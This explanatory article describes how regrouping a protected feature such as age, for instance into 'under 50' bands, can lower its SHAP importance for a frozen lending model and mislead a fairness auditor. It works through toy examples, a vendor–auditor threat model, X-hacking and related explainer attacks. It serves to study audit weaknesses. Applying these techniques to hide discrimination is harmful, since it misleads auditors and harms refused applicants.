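# Hiding a model's reliance on protected features by changing how the data are represented

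## What does a feature-importance explanation tell an auditor?

A feature-importance explanation gives each input of a machine-learning model a number, which people read as how far that input pushed a particular prediction up or down. Lenders, employers and auditors use these explanations to check whether a decision relied on a protected feature, an input such as age or race whose use in decisions the law forbids or restricts. But the number depends on both the model and how someone represents the input's values before the explanation software reads them, so a company can make a protected feature look unimportant without changing the model.

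*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) introduces the problem with a hypothetical lender that uses a model to approve or refuse loans. The model refuses Ann, a 30-year-old with a bachelor's degree who would have repaid. To find out whether her age was the reason, the lender runs SHAP, a software library that computes feature-importance numbers. With Ann's exact age as input, SHAP rates age as highly important. Worried about a lawsuit, the lender keeps the model fixed, replaces every exact age with one of two ranges, under 50 or 50 and over, and runs SHAP again. Age now gets a much lower importance for Ann, roughly because being 30 is unusual among the lender's applicants but being under 50 is not. On a real record from US census data, the same kind of regrouping moved age from first to fifth among the features.

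Ann's refusal is the same in both runs. An auditor, who checks the model using the data and access the vendor supplies, would probably draw different conclusions from the two lists, even though neither list contains an arithmetic mistake.

### From a score to an attribution

Ann's lender uses a tabular classifier, a model that reads one row of a table and sorts it into one of two classes, here approve or refuse. Each column is a feature. Such a model usually computes a score, often an estimated probability, and the vendor approves everyone whose score is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.97 both lead to approval. Feature-importance numbers explain the score, so they explain the decision only indirectly.

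SHAP takes its arithmetic from the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of joint work. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees choose to work that day. To find one employee's share, take every possible group of the others, work out how much the profit rises when she joins that group, and average the rises with suitable weights. In a model, the features stand in for the employees and the score for the profit. For a feature $i$ in a set $N$ of $n$ features, the Shapley value is

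$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $S$ is a coalition, meaning any group of features (possibly empty) that excludes $i$, $|S|$ is the number of features in it, and $v(S)$ is the score the model would give if only those features were known. The fraction is the weight, which equals the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when all the features are put in random order. The result, $\phi_i$, is feature $i$'s attribution for this one prediction.

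$v(S)$ is awkward to compute because the model needs a value for every feature. A model trained on age and education cannot run on education alone. SHAP usually fills in the missing values from background data, a set of reference cases such as a sample of the training rows. It keeps Ann's own values for the features in the coalition $S$, copies the others from each background row in turn, runs the model on the resulting rows and averages the scores.

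Hwang and colleagues compare Ann with three other applicants who all get their loans: Bob, who is 40 and has a bachelor's degree; Cat, who is 50 and finished high school; and Dan, who is 40 and has a master's degree. Suppose these three are the background data, the threshold is 0.5, and the scores are made up to agree with the four decisions. The two features, age and education, form four coalitions.

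| Known features | Rows that the model scores | Scores | Average, $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bob, Cat and Dan as they are | 0.75, 0.55, 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Age | Age 30 with a bachelor's, high school, a master's | 0.40, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Education | A bachelor's at ages 40, 50, 40 | 0.75, 0.90, 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Age and education | Ann as she is | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With two features, each weight is one half. Adding age to the empty coalition lowers the average from 0.70 to 0.40, a change of −0.30. Adding age after education lowers it from 0.80 to 0.40, a change of −0.40. The attribution of age is the mean of these changes, −0.35. Education adds 0.10 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after age, so its attribution is +0.05. By convention, the absolute size of an attribution is its importance and the sign is its direction. Age therefore ranks first in Ann's explanation, and it counted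 against her.

The numbers also add up. Start from the base value, the average score over the background data, which is 0.70. Subtract 0.35, add 0.05, and the result is 0.40, Ann's score. In general,

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output for the case and $\phi_0$ is the base value. Game theorists call this property efficiency. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, call it local accuracy. It fixes the total that the features have to share. It does not by itself fix the share of any one of them: −0.05 for age and −0.25 for education would also lead from 0.70 to 0.40.

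An attribution is always a comparison with the background data. If Bob, Cat and Dan had all been 30, putting in Ann's age would have changed nothing and age would have received zero, even though Ann and the model were the same. The background rows also have to be valid inputs for the model. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, used 40 real census records instead of averaged ones, because an average of two occupation codes is a fraction that matches no occupation.

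The sum grows quickly with more features. Patel's model has 12, which makes 4,096 coalitions for each explanation. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, can therefore sample coalitions and estimate the attributions by weighted regression, so two runs on the same case may differ a little.

Copying values from background rows ignores any connection between the known features and the missing ones, so a spliced row may describe a 19-year-old with a doctorate. Attributions computed this way are marginal Shapley values. Conditional Shapley values average only over replacements that are plausible given the known features. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, point out that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but proposed an estimation method that yields marginal ones, and that almost all software packages still compute marginal values. Chen, Janizek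 and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict mortality within five years without using body mass index. The marginal value of body mass index was zero, which correctly reflects how the model works, but its conditional value was not zero because it correlates with features the model did use. Conditional values can therefore show an auditor a sensitive feature that a model never received, but they can also credit a feature even if changing it would not change the score.

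LIME, another widely used explainer, does not use coalitions. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and Singh (2016) proposed explaining a prediction by fitting a simple model in its neighbourhood. The software generates variations on Ann's row, collects the classifier's score for each, gives more weight to the variations that resemble her, and fits a linear formula to the scores. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. The coefficient for age is the rate at which the score changes with age near Ann, whereas the SHAP attribution is how far her age moved the score from the average. LIME's coefficients also need not add up to the score. Lundberg and Lee attribute this to LIME's weighting scheme, which its designers chose by rule of thumb.

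### The same people in different forms

All these calculations use feature values in a form that somebody has already chosen. The form in which a feature's values reach a model or an explainer is called its representation. Two routine choices of representation matter most here.

Binning, which Hwang and colleagues call bucketization, replaces the exact values of a numerical feature with a smaller number of ranges. The ranges may have equal widths, or each may hold about the same number of people. A model trained on exact ages still needs a number in the age column, so the analyst picks one value, such as the median or midpoint, to represent everyone in the range. This value is called the bin representative. One-hot encoding turns a categorical feature into a yes-or-no column for each category.

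| Person | Exact age | Age range | Median of the range | Education | High school? | Bachelor's? | Master's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30 | Under 50 | 40 | Bachelor's | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob | 40 | Under 50 | 40 | Bachelor's | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat | 50 | 50 and over | 50 | High school | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | 40 | Under 50 | 40 | Master's | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After binning, Ann's age is recorded as 40, and nothing in the table distinguishes her from Bob. Ages can change by more than this in real data. When Patel divided the ages in a census dataset into three ranges of equal width and replaced each age with the midpoint of its range, everyone below 41.3 became 29.2. With three ranges containing roughly equal numbers of people, everyone from 44 to 90 became 67.

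One-hot encoding keeps all the information in a feature but splits its attribution across several columns. If the explainers had worked on the one-hot columns in Patel's data, occupation would have received 15 separate numbers, none of them the importance of occupation as a whole. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a racially biased lending decision, where an explanation may assign one large positive number to the applicant's being White and another to the applicant's not being Black, although both express the same fact. They therefore add up the attributions of all the race columns. This is sensible, but attributions of opposite sign partly cancel. It also leaves open how many race categories there should be. The survey data that Hwang and colleagues used have eight, and analysts often merge the small ones into an "other" group.

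### What a large number for age or race suggests

An auditor has to distinguish between two ideas in US discrimination law. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) describes disparate treatment as intentional harm based on race, sex, disability or another forbidden ground, and disparate impact as disproportionate and unjustified harm to a group from a rule that looks neutral, whatever anyone intended. For example, an employer who requires stockroom workers to be at least six feet tall excludes far more women than men without mentioning sex, and would have to show that the job needs the height. The legal standing of disparate impact is in dispute. A 2025 executive order made enforcing it a low priority for federal agencies, and *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) reports that the Justice Department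 issued an opinion against its use in employment law in June 2026.

A large attribution for a protected feature is relevant to disparate treatment. The marginal Shapley value of age is zero if changing the entry in the age column never changes the score. If the value differs from zero by more than sampling error, the model's formula responds to age. A large value means that Ann's age moved her score far from where a typical applicant's age would have put it. This comes close to telling a court or regulator whether she would have fared differently at another age, which they might ask. Researchers routinely interpret attributions this way. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026), for example, takes high SHAP values for age, education and marital status in a model of credit default as evidence of heavy reliance on demographic features. That seems fair as evidence that the model uses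 these features, but it doesn't establish intent, because a model can pick up a dependence on age from its training data without anyone having wanted it.

A small attribution to a protected feature is much weaker evidence than a large one, since other features can carry the same information. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives this as the reason that deleting the protected feature from the data does not produce equal treatment. A feature that stands in for a protected one is called a proxy. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) discusses a distinction between simple proxies and complex ones, in which several features jointly indicate the protected characteristic.

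Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, trained a model on census data to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, then retrained it with a penalty on any influence of sex. The attribution of sex fell to zero, correctly, because the new model's output no longer depended on the sex column. The attributions of marital status and of the person's relationship within the household rose instead. The two models agreed on more than 98% of the test cases, and the gap between the sexes in the expected rate of favourable predictions fell only from 0.193 to 0.184.

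An auditor might respond by looking at the attributions of likely proxies, but these can change when the model is retrained. When two features are strongly correlated and about equally useful, a training algorithm can produce a model that relies mainly on either one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives the example of a model in which zip code is the third most important feature. Retraining with a different random seed could put zip code eighth and income third. The paper argues that, for such pairs of features, a SHAP audit of a single trained model is about as reliable as a coin toss, and it recommends training many models and combining their attributions.

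A low attribution also does not show that groups fare equally, which is the concern of disparate impact. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026), in *FairLint-DL*, trained a neural network on the same kind of census data. Race had an average SHAP importance of 0.010, against 0.690 for age and 0.891 for years of education, yet the lowest rate of favourable predictions among the racial groups they compared was only 0.564 times the highest. They suspect that other features acted as proxies for race, which is plausible, but they did not trace which ones were responsible.

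Conditional Shapley values give credit to correlated features, but they can still be zero for a protected feature when the model's outputs differ between protected groups. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Let a feature $X_1$ take the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 with equal probability, let the protected feature be $Z = X_1^2$, and let the model's output be $X_1$. The model does not use $Z$, so the marginal Shapley value of $Z$ is zero. The conditional value is also zero, because knowing $Z$ leaves the average of $X_1$ at zero. Yet the outputs are always −1 or 1 for the group with $Z = 1$, and −2 or 2 for the group with $Z = 4$. With an approval threshold of 1.5, nobody in the first group would be approved, while half of the second group would be.

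Equal outcomes do not establish equal treatment. Mougan and colleagues construct a model that adds two features whose distributions are swapped between two groups. The model's output has the same distribution in both groups, so comparing outcomes reveals no difference, but each feature's attributions differ between the groups.

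## Who can change what, and what does the auditor see?

An auditor cannot tell from outcomes alone whether a model treats people differently because of their age or race, so the auditor has good reason to look at the attributions. This gives a vendor with something to hide good reason to influence them. Hwang and colleagues describe the situation as a threat model, which specifies what an attacker wants, what the attacker can change and what the other side can observe.

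### The vendor and the auditor

The vendor controls everything before the audit. It holds the data, can inspect the model's internals, and decides how to turn raw records into the columns the model reads. It wants the model to use the protected feature, presumably because the feature helps predict who will repay, but it wants SHAP to rank that feature low in the audit.

The auditor has much less access. Hwang and colleagues give the auditor a static copy of the data, already prepared for modelling, and black-box access to the model, so the auditor can submit rows and read the scores but cannot see the formula. The auditor can run SHAP on anyone in the dataset and count how often age ranks near the top, but cannot redo the data preparation. If the vendor has replaced exact ages with bin representatives, the auditor sees 40 for Ann instead of her exact age, 30.

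In the story of Ann, the lender runs SHAP itself and keeps the explanation it prefers. This is easier than deceiving an auditor, because whoever receives the explanation sees only a list of features and numbers. In the audit scenario, the auditor runs a standard explainer on the real model and still gets a misleading ranking.

The manipulation has to leave two things intact. The real decisions stay as they were without any effort from the vendor, since the live model goes on receiving exact ages. The explanations also have to agree with those decisions. Hwang and colleagues call an explanation faithful if its attributions add up to the decision that the model originally made, and fidelity is the share of people for whom this holds. In slightly simplified notation, the vendor's problem is

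$$\max_{\tau}\ \operatorname{rank}_{\tau}(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lambda(\tau) > \epsilon$$

Here $\tau$ is a way of regrouping the protected feature $a$, $\operatorname{rank}_{\tau}(a)$ is the feature's rank after the regrouping, $\lambda(\tau)$ is the fidelity, and $\epsilon$ is a minimum the vendor chooses. Rank 1 is the most important, so a larger number makes age look less important. The constraint allows some explanations that contradict the original decision. To notice one, the auditor would need a record of the original decisions, which Hwang and colleagues do not list among the things the auditor receives.

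Each step depends on an assumption about the auditor. The vendor can replace exact ages with age bands only if the auditor can't get the exact ages elsewhere, such as from the original application forms. The vendor also relies on the auditor testing only the supplied rows, because a model that accepts 40 in the age column will usually accept 30 as well.

The most delicate assumption is that the auditor believes the live model receives bands too, or never asks whether it does. The bands are easy to see. Hwang and colleagues used twelve age bands for the census record on which age's rank fell from first to fifth, so the age column would contain at most twelve different values across all 46,144 people in that dataset. An auditor who noticed this would learn that somebody had grouped the ages, but not whether they had done so only in the audit copy. Finally, the auditor has to find a low rank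 reassuring, although a low rank is weak evidence even when nobody has interfered.

### Three situations that look alike

A vendor can group ages during three different activities, only one of which is the attack that Hwang and colleagues describe.

| What the vendor does | Model learns from | Live model receives | Explainer receives | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds and runs a model on age bands | Bands | Bands | Bands | Yes, if the old model used exact ages |
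| Explains an exact-age model using bands (the attack) | Exact ages | Exact ages | Bands | None |
| Searches for a model whose explanation looks better | Varies with each attempt | The chosen model's own inputs | The chosen model's own inputs | Many times |

When a lender builds and runs a model on age bands, the explainer uses the same inputs as the live model. A model that receives only "under 50" cannot treat Ann, at 30, differently from an otherwise identical applicant of 45. If age now matters less in her explanation, it may well matter less in the lender's decision. Hwang and colleagues studied this situation in their sensitivity experiments, training a new model for every set of bins. Such a model can still discriminate by age, for example between applicants of 49 and 50, but the auditor sees data in the same form as the data used to make the decisions.

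In the attack, the lender still uses exact ages, so Ann's age of 30 counts against her in the live decision. The explainer, however, analyzes a 40-year-old applicant. Its arithmetic is correct for a 40-year-old with Ann's other characteristics, but the applicant the lender refused is 30.

A vendor that searches over models trains many candidates, looks at the explanation of each, and keeps one in which age ranks low. If the vendor deploys that model, the explanation describes the live system, but some applicants may get different decisions, and the model may use proxies in place of age. If the vendor shows the auditor the chosen model but keeps running the old one, it deceives the auditor about which model is in use.

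Hwang and colleagues are not entirely consistent about whether the attack involves retraining. They say that in their experiments they trained the model on the original ages, held it fixed and changed only the explainer's inputs. Ann's story and the census example have the same design. But their formal definition puts the grouping before training, and they add that the model will "always be trained on data with the transformed feature". If so, each grouping would produce its own model, and the attack would need the retraining that they say it avoids.

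The formal definition also replaces each age with the number of its bin (0, 1, 2 and so on). A model trained on bin numbers could use them, but a frozen model trained on exact ages would treat bin 2 as an age of two years. In the census example, Hwang and colleagues instead used the median age in each range, which a frozen model can process as usual.

The frozen-model reading fits the reported experiments better. Hwang and colleagues say this is how the attack differs from their retraining experiments, and Patel understands the attack the same way. The fidelity figures don't settle the question, because a retrained model could also disagree with some of the original decisions. The frozen-model reading does leave the race experiment partly unexplained. A model trained on separate columns for White and Black applicants has no column for the two groups combined, and Hwang and colleagues do not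 explain which values they gave the model. Their age results are therefore stronger evidence about the attack than their race results.

### Why grouping looks innocent

Grouping is routine in credit scoring. In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, Poretschkin (2026) writes that credit scoring systems often combine partly automated binning with logistic regression, a simple statistical model that turns a weighted sum into a probability. The result can be a scorecard, which is a table of points for each applicant characteristic. In Poretschkin's example, a monthly income of 3,000 or less subtracts 4 points, an income just above 7,000 adds 3, and two or more late payments subtract 29.

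Many practitioners consider binning the most relevant part of building a scorecard, according to *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020). Software proposes the bins, and an analyst then checks them one variable at a time and changes them where necessary. This check lets the analyst make sure that each variable has a plausible relation to the outcome, and dividing a variable into bins lets a linear model fit a curved relation.

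Analysts treat age like any other variable. MathWorks, a software company, illustrates scorecards with age groups such as "up to 25" and "25 to 40". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer credit in the United States, also treats age bands as a normal part of lending. Its official commentary in *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* gives instructions for lenders that award points by age category or use a separate scorecard for applicants in their twenties or younger.

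The practice extends beyond lending. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) listed nine decisions that an analyst might make when building a model to predict who has public health insurance. One was whether to keep age as exact values, group it into ten-year bins, or split it into three or four groups of about equal size. Another was whether to keep small racial groups in the data. The nine decisions allowed 61,440 combinations. Simson and colleagues deliberately focused on choices for which analysts seldom consider an alternative, or which they do not recognise as choices.

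An honest analyst and a dishonest one could therefore hand over the same file. Patel observes that analysts rarely record such choices alongside the explanation. Oddly placed boundaries would not prove much either, because scorecard analysts move boundaries by hand for legitimate reasons. To show that a vendor chose its age bands to hide something, an investigator would probably need records from the vendor's own computers, such as emails about the choice or the logs of a program that tried hundreds of boundaries and noted where age ranked each time.

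The wide use of scorecards doesn't show that it is normal to explain an exact-age model with age bands, though, because scorecards are built on bands and receive them in use. A vendor caught doing this would need another reason, perhaps that it had coarsened the ages to protect applicants' privacy or make the explanations easier to read. Either might be true, but the vendor would still have to explain why the audit copy differed from what the live model received, which would be more awkward than explaining why it drew a line at 50.

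### Many defensible choices

*X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) examines how much an analyst can influence the reported explanation just by choosing among acceptable methods. The name comes from p-hacking, the practice of trying many statistical analyses and reporting only the ones with a significant result. An X-hacker tries many combinations of data preparation, model type and settings, and reports a model whose explanation supports the desired conclusion. Every choice behind that model could pass peer review, but the analyst misleads readers by leaving out the other models.

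Sharma and colleagues tested the idea on 23 public datasets. For each, they trained an ordinary model as a baseline and noted its most important feature. They then looked for a defensible model in which that feature was not among the three most important. For this test, they counted a model as defensible if it was at least as accurate as the baseline. A program that optimized for both high accuracy and low SHAP importance for that feature found such a model within an hour for 15 of the datasets, and in under six minutes for 14 of those. On a credit-approval dataset, it took 2 minutes and 17 seconds.

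In a longer experiment on the four most important features of each dataset, 92 in all, the searches found no defensible model for 20. Simulations suggested that this happened because an analyst can move importance away from a feature without losing accuracy only if other features carry some of the same information.

X-hacking needs retraining, so it belongs with the search over models, not the attack on a frozen model. The attack also doesn't need another feature to replace age, because it works by making Ann's age look more typical. In both cases, though, the vendor can defend the choice it reports with a sound reason and not mention the ones it rejected. A vendor could also combine the two, since age bands are among the preparation steps that a search over models can vary.

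### Other ways to mislead an explainer

Researchers had already found other ways to produce misleading explanations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) altered the model so that it still made biased decisions about real applicants while the explainers' output looked harmless. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) left the model unchanged and chose a background sample that reduced the attribution of a sensitive feature by up to 90%. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, point out that a company can also change the explainer or its settings until it gets a convenient explanation.

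Hwang and colleagues argue that binning is harder to forbid than selective sampling, because analysts have legitimate reasons to group values, whereas an audit procedure can prohibit choosing a biased sample as manipulation. That seems right for a blanket ban on binning. A narrower rule could require the audit data to have the same form as the live data, and analysts could still build models on whatever bands they liked.

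Binning a frozen model's inputs also doesn't change the model. Patel computed a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, from a trained model's parameters and found the same hash after all the explanations were complete. An auditor could use a hash to confirm that the vendor had handed over the live model, but in this attack the check would succeed without revealing anything about the age column.

*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), a survey, classifies attacks on fairness measures by whether the attacker changes the data, the model or both. Under this scheme the binning attack changes the data, though whether it falsifies them depends on the entry. "Under 50" is true of Ann, but the frozen model needs a number to produce a score, and the number used, 40, is not her age.

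### How realistic is the audit?

Hwang and colleagues adapted their scenario from Laberge and colleagues, who explain more fully why an auditor might depend on the company's data. In Laberge and colleagues' version, the company first hands over the model's outputs for everyone in its dataset, grouped by the sensitive feature. The auditor finds a gap between the groups, and the company replies that other, acceptable features account for it. To test this claim, the auditor uses SHAP, which requires full records. Both sides agree that the company will supply only a sample of these to protect privacy.

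This negotiation is believable, but Laberge's auditor has more ways to check the model than the one Hwang and colleagues describe. Laberge's auditor already has the genuine outputs and can test whether the sample looks like a fair draw from them. Those outputs might also expose age bands, because a row with an altered age can produce a score that is not among them. The auditor is also allowed to query the model at any point, and so could vary Ann's age directly.

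The weaker position that Hwang and colleagues assume seems plausible for a consultant who works from files the vendor has prepared. It is less plausible for a regulator who can demand raw records and inspect the whole pipeline, unless the regulator does not think to use that power. A rejected applicant who receives only a finished explanation is in an even weaker position than the consultant.

Goethals and colleagues say the main reasons a company might manipulate explanations include avoiding liability, making a profit and promoting its own beliefs. They describe a bank that lends mainly to one demographic group without justification. The bank could tell a refused applicant that twice the income would have secured the loan, and not mention that belonging to that group would have done so too. They also note that the party supplying the explanation may have no authority over the model. That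 party could still change how the inputs are represented to the explainer.

None of these works documents a real vendor hiding its use of a protected feature by regrouping the data. Hwang and colleagues experimented only on public survey data. Sharma and colleagues say they have no evidence of X-hacking in practice. Real cases could still go unnoticed, because an auditor who saw only the prepared data might see no sign of the manipulation.

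## Why does grouping values change a feature's importance?

Recording Ann's age as 40 instead of 30 lowers its importance in her explanation, but many other changes to the age column would have no effect. If the lender recorded ages in months and added a step to the model that divides them by 12, every applicant's score and attributions would stay the same. Grouping changes the importance because "under 50" doesn't distinguish Ann's age from Bob's, whereas an age in months still determines the age in years.

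### Changes of form that leave attributions alone

Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2022), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, prove a general version of this result. Let $t$ be a function that transforms each feature separately and that one can undo, such as years into months. Let $\tilde f$ be the model rewritten to match, so that it first undoes the transformation and then computes the old score: $\tilde f(u) = f(t^{-1}(u))$. Then for every feature $i$,

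$$\phi_i(\tilde f, t(x)) = \phi_i(f, x)$$

Marginal Shapley values stay the same because the rewritten model gives the same score as before to every row that mixes the applicant's values with background values. The average for every coalition is therefore unchanged, and the Shapley formula uses only those averages. Amoukou and colleagues prove the same result for conditional Shapley values, assuming that the transformation and its inverse are smooth. Their proof also requires the conditional averages to stay the same, which they do because learning that someone is 360 months old gives the same information as learning that the person is 30.

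Other researchers consider this kind of invariance desirable in a method. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, compare attribution methods partly by whether they satisfy a version of it, which requires that a temperature get the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, prove it for a global measure, which divides the variance of a model's output among the features instead of explaining one prediction.

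The model has to change along with the data. If a frozen model received ages in months without a step to convert them back to years, it would treat Ann as a 360-year-old. Retraining on the new values can't replace that step because, as Amoukou and colleagues point out, training on transformed data will generally produce a different model.

The theorem doesn't cover binning because binning is irreversible. The lender refused Ann and approved Bob, but their rows are identical after binning, so no rewritten model could reproduce both decisions. Merging two race categories loses information in the same way.

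Binning doesn't change a feature's attributions if the model already treats all the values in each bin alike. A decision tree compares features with fixed thresholds, so it may treat everyone between 35 and 42 alike. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, prove that a tree's marginal attributions are constant within each cell of the grid that its thresholds form. If no age bin crosses a threshold, replacing each person's age with the bin's representative value keeps that person in the same cell, so no attribution changes. Likewise, if a lender's scorecard already uses age bands, applying the same bands again has no effect. But a model made of hundreds of trees probably has thresholds at many ages, and two or three wide bins would cross most of them.

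### The attribution belongs to a different applicant

Let $q$ be a quantizer, a function that replaces an applicant's age with a representative value for its bin and leaves the other features unchanged. A vendor could put $q$ in front of the frozen model $f$, making a combined model $f \circ q$ that rounds the age before scoring, and let the auditor explain the original rows. Or it could leave the model alone and give the auditor rows with the ages already rounded. Patel proves that KernelSHAP gives the same attributions either way.

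The proof follows one mixed row through the calculation. Let $\operatorname{splice}(x, b, S)$ be the row that takes the features in coalition $S$ from the applicant $x$ and the rest from a background row $b$. If $S$ contains age, the row has the applicant's age, and otherwise it has the background person's age. Rounding that age after the splice gives the same number as rounding both people's ages beforehand:

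$$q(\operatorname{splice}(x, b, S)) = \operatorname{splice}(q(x), q(b), S)$$

Now score both sides with $f$ and average over the background data $B$. The left side gives the coalition's value for the model $f \circ q$, the applicant $x$ and the background $B$. The right side gives its value for the model $f$, the applicant $q(x)$ and the background $q(B)$, in which every age is rounded. The two values agree for every coalition, including the empty one, so

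$$\operatorname{SHAP}(f \circ q,\, x,\, B) = \operatorname{SHAP}(f,\, q(x),\, q(B))$$

The identity still holds when KernelSHAP samples coalitions instead of using all of them, as long as both calculations use the same sample. Patel computed both sides of the identity for 12 census records under two ways of binning age, and they were exactly equal in every case.

So SHAP correctly explains the frozen model's score, but for a different applicant. In the earlier example with made-up scores, binning changes Ann's age from 30 to 40 and leaves the ages of Bob, Cat and Dan, the background applicants, unchanged. For the calculation, suppose also that a 40-year-old who finished only high school would score 0.49.

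| Known features | Average score with Ann at 30 | Average score with Ann at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Age | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Education | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Age and education | 0.40 | 0.75 |

With Ann's age at 40, adding age changes the average by −0.02 if it comes first and by −0.05 if it comes after education. Its attribution is −0.035, a tenth of the original −0.35. Education's attribution rises from +0.05 to +0.085 and now ranks first, even though the education column is unchanged, because in this model the effect of education depends on age.

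In this example, the new explanation adds up to 0.75, which is high enough for a loan, even though Ann was refused one. To keep the explanation consistent with her refusal, the vendor needs bins that lower the importance of age but keep her score below the threshold.

Patel infers from the identity that when an attribution changes in this design, the effects of the new representation and the new input cannot be separated, so the change is not due to the explainer alone. In Patel's view, whether SHAP's response is good or bad depends on what the user believes the explanation is about. For an auditor asking why the lender refused Ann, the fault seems to lie in the data. SHAP would be a worse tool if it gave a 30-year-old and a 40-year-old the same explanation when the model scores them differently.

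Grouping also changes the background data used as the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that dependence on the baseline is not strictly a failure, since different baselines correspond to different questions. It becomes a problem if researchers don't state their baseline, or if they present the result as the only correct one. By that standard, a lender could honestly compare a 40-year-old with a background of rounded ages if it disclosed this baseline and did not claim that the 40-year-old was Ann.

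Some SHAP software doesn't use separate background data. The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for tree-based models, instead uses the proportions of training cases that went each way at each split. If the model is frozen, those proportions come from exact ages, so binning the audit data would change the applicant's recorded age but not the ages of the people she is compared with.

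The identity does not hold for LIME. If the vendor puts the quantizer in front of the model, LIME varies the exact age, but the score changes only when the age crosses a bin boundary, so LIME fits a straight line to a step function. If the vendor supplies rounded rows instead, LIME fits its line to the original model's scores around the rounded age. Patel compared the two calculations on the same people and found that the coefficients differed by up to 0.016.

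The difference could matter in an audit. Suppose the score rises by 0.01 for each year of age. An auditor who ran LIME on that model using rounded ages would still find a slope of about 0.01 per year, because a straight line has the same slope at 34 as at 22. The SHAP attribution would change, because it depends on how far the age is from the average.

### Six ages and two bins

The same straight-line model shows who gains and who loses importance. When a model adds up separate linear contributions, the marginal attribution of a feature has a short formula, which Filom and colleagues give as a standard example:

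$$\phi_{\text{age}} = c\,(x_{\text{age}} - \text{mean age in the background})$$

Here $c$, the change in the score per year of age, is 0.01. Suppose the background contains six people aged 22, 30, 38, 46, 54 and 62, whose mean age is 42. They fall into two bins, people under 50, with a median age of 34, and people of 50 or over, with a median age of 58. Rounding each age to its bin's median leaves the mean at 42, because in both bins the median happens to equal the mean.

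| Exact age | Attribution of exact age | Rounded age | Attribution of rounded age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | −0.20 | 34 | −0.08 |
| 30 | −0.12 | 34 | −0.08 |
| 38 | −0.04 | 34 | −0.08 |
| 46 | +0.04 | 34 | −0.08 |
| 54 | +0.12 | 58 | +0.16 |
| 62 | +0.20 | 58 | +0.16 |

For example, a 22-year-old applicant might have an attribution of −0.20 for exact age and −0.15 for a short credit history, so age ranks higher. Binning age changes its attribution to −0.08, and credit history now ranks higher even though its attribution is unchanged. If the average score is 0.60 and no other features matter, the average and the two attributions add up to 0.25 before binning and 0.37 after. Both totals are below a threshold of 0.5, so the new explanation is still consistent with the refusal.

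For the 46-year-old, however, binning doubles the importance of age and changes its sign. With the exact age, it helped slightly, by 0.04. After binning, it appears to hurt by 0.08. Age also becomes more important for the people aged 38 and 54. In this example, binning hides the role of age for people at the ends of the range and exaggerates it for people near the middle.

Binning lowers a person's attribution in this model when it moves the person's age closer to the mean of the rounded ages. Hwang and colleagues explain Ann's result by saying that being 30 is unusual but being under 50 is not. This is a helpful first intuition, but the formula depends on distance from the mean, not on how common a value is. If half the background were 22 and the other half 62, both ages would be very common, yet everyone's age would have an attribution of −0.20 or +0.20.

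This gives the vendor a reason to try different boundaries. Suppose it moves the boundary from 50 to 60. The five youngest people now share a bin with a median of 38, and the 62-year-old is alone. The 22-year-old's age attribution shrinks to −0.04, while the 62-year-old's stays at +0.20. A vendor worried about complaints from young applicants would prefer this boundary, and "under 60" sounds as natural as "under 50".

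The vendor can also choose which value represents each bin. Patel notes that the mean, the most common value or a bin number would behave differently from the midpoint. At the extreme, the vendor could use 49 for everyone under 50 and 50 for everyone else. All the attributions of age would then lie between −0.004 and +0.007. But the 22-year-old would be explained as a 49-year-old, and the explanation would add up to 0.52, contradicting the refusal. It would also be hard to defend using 49 to represent a group whose median is 34.

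### Why the average falls less than one person's number

Binning reduces the average absolute value of the six attributions from 0.12 to about 0.107, a fall of 11%, even though the 22-year-old's attribution falls by 60%. Increases for the people near the middle offset much of the decrease for the others. An auditor who looked only at averages could therefore miss large changes in individual explanations.

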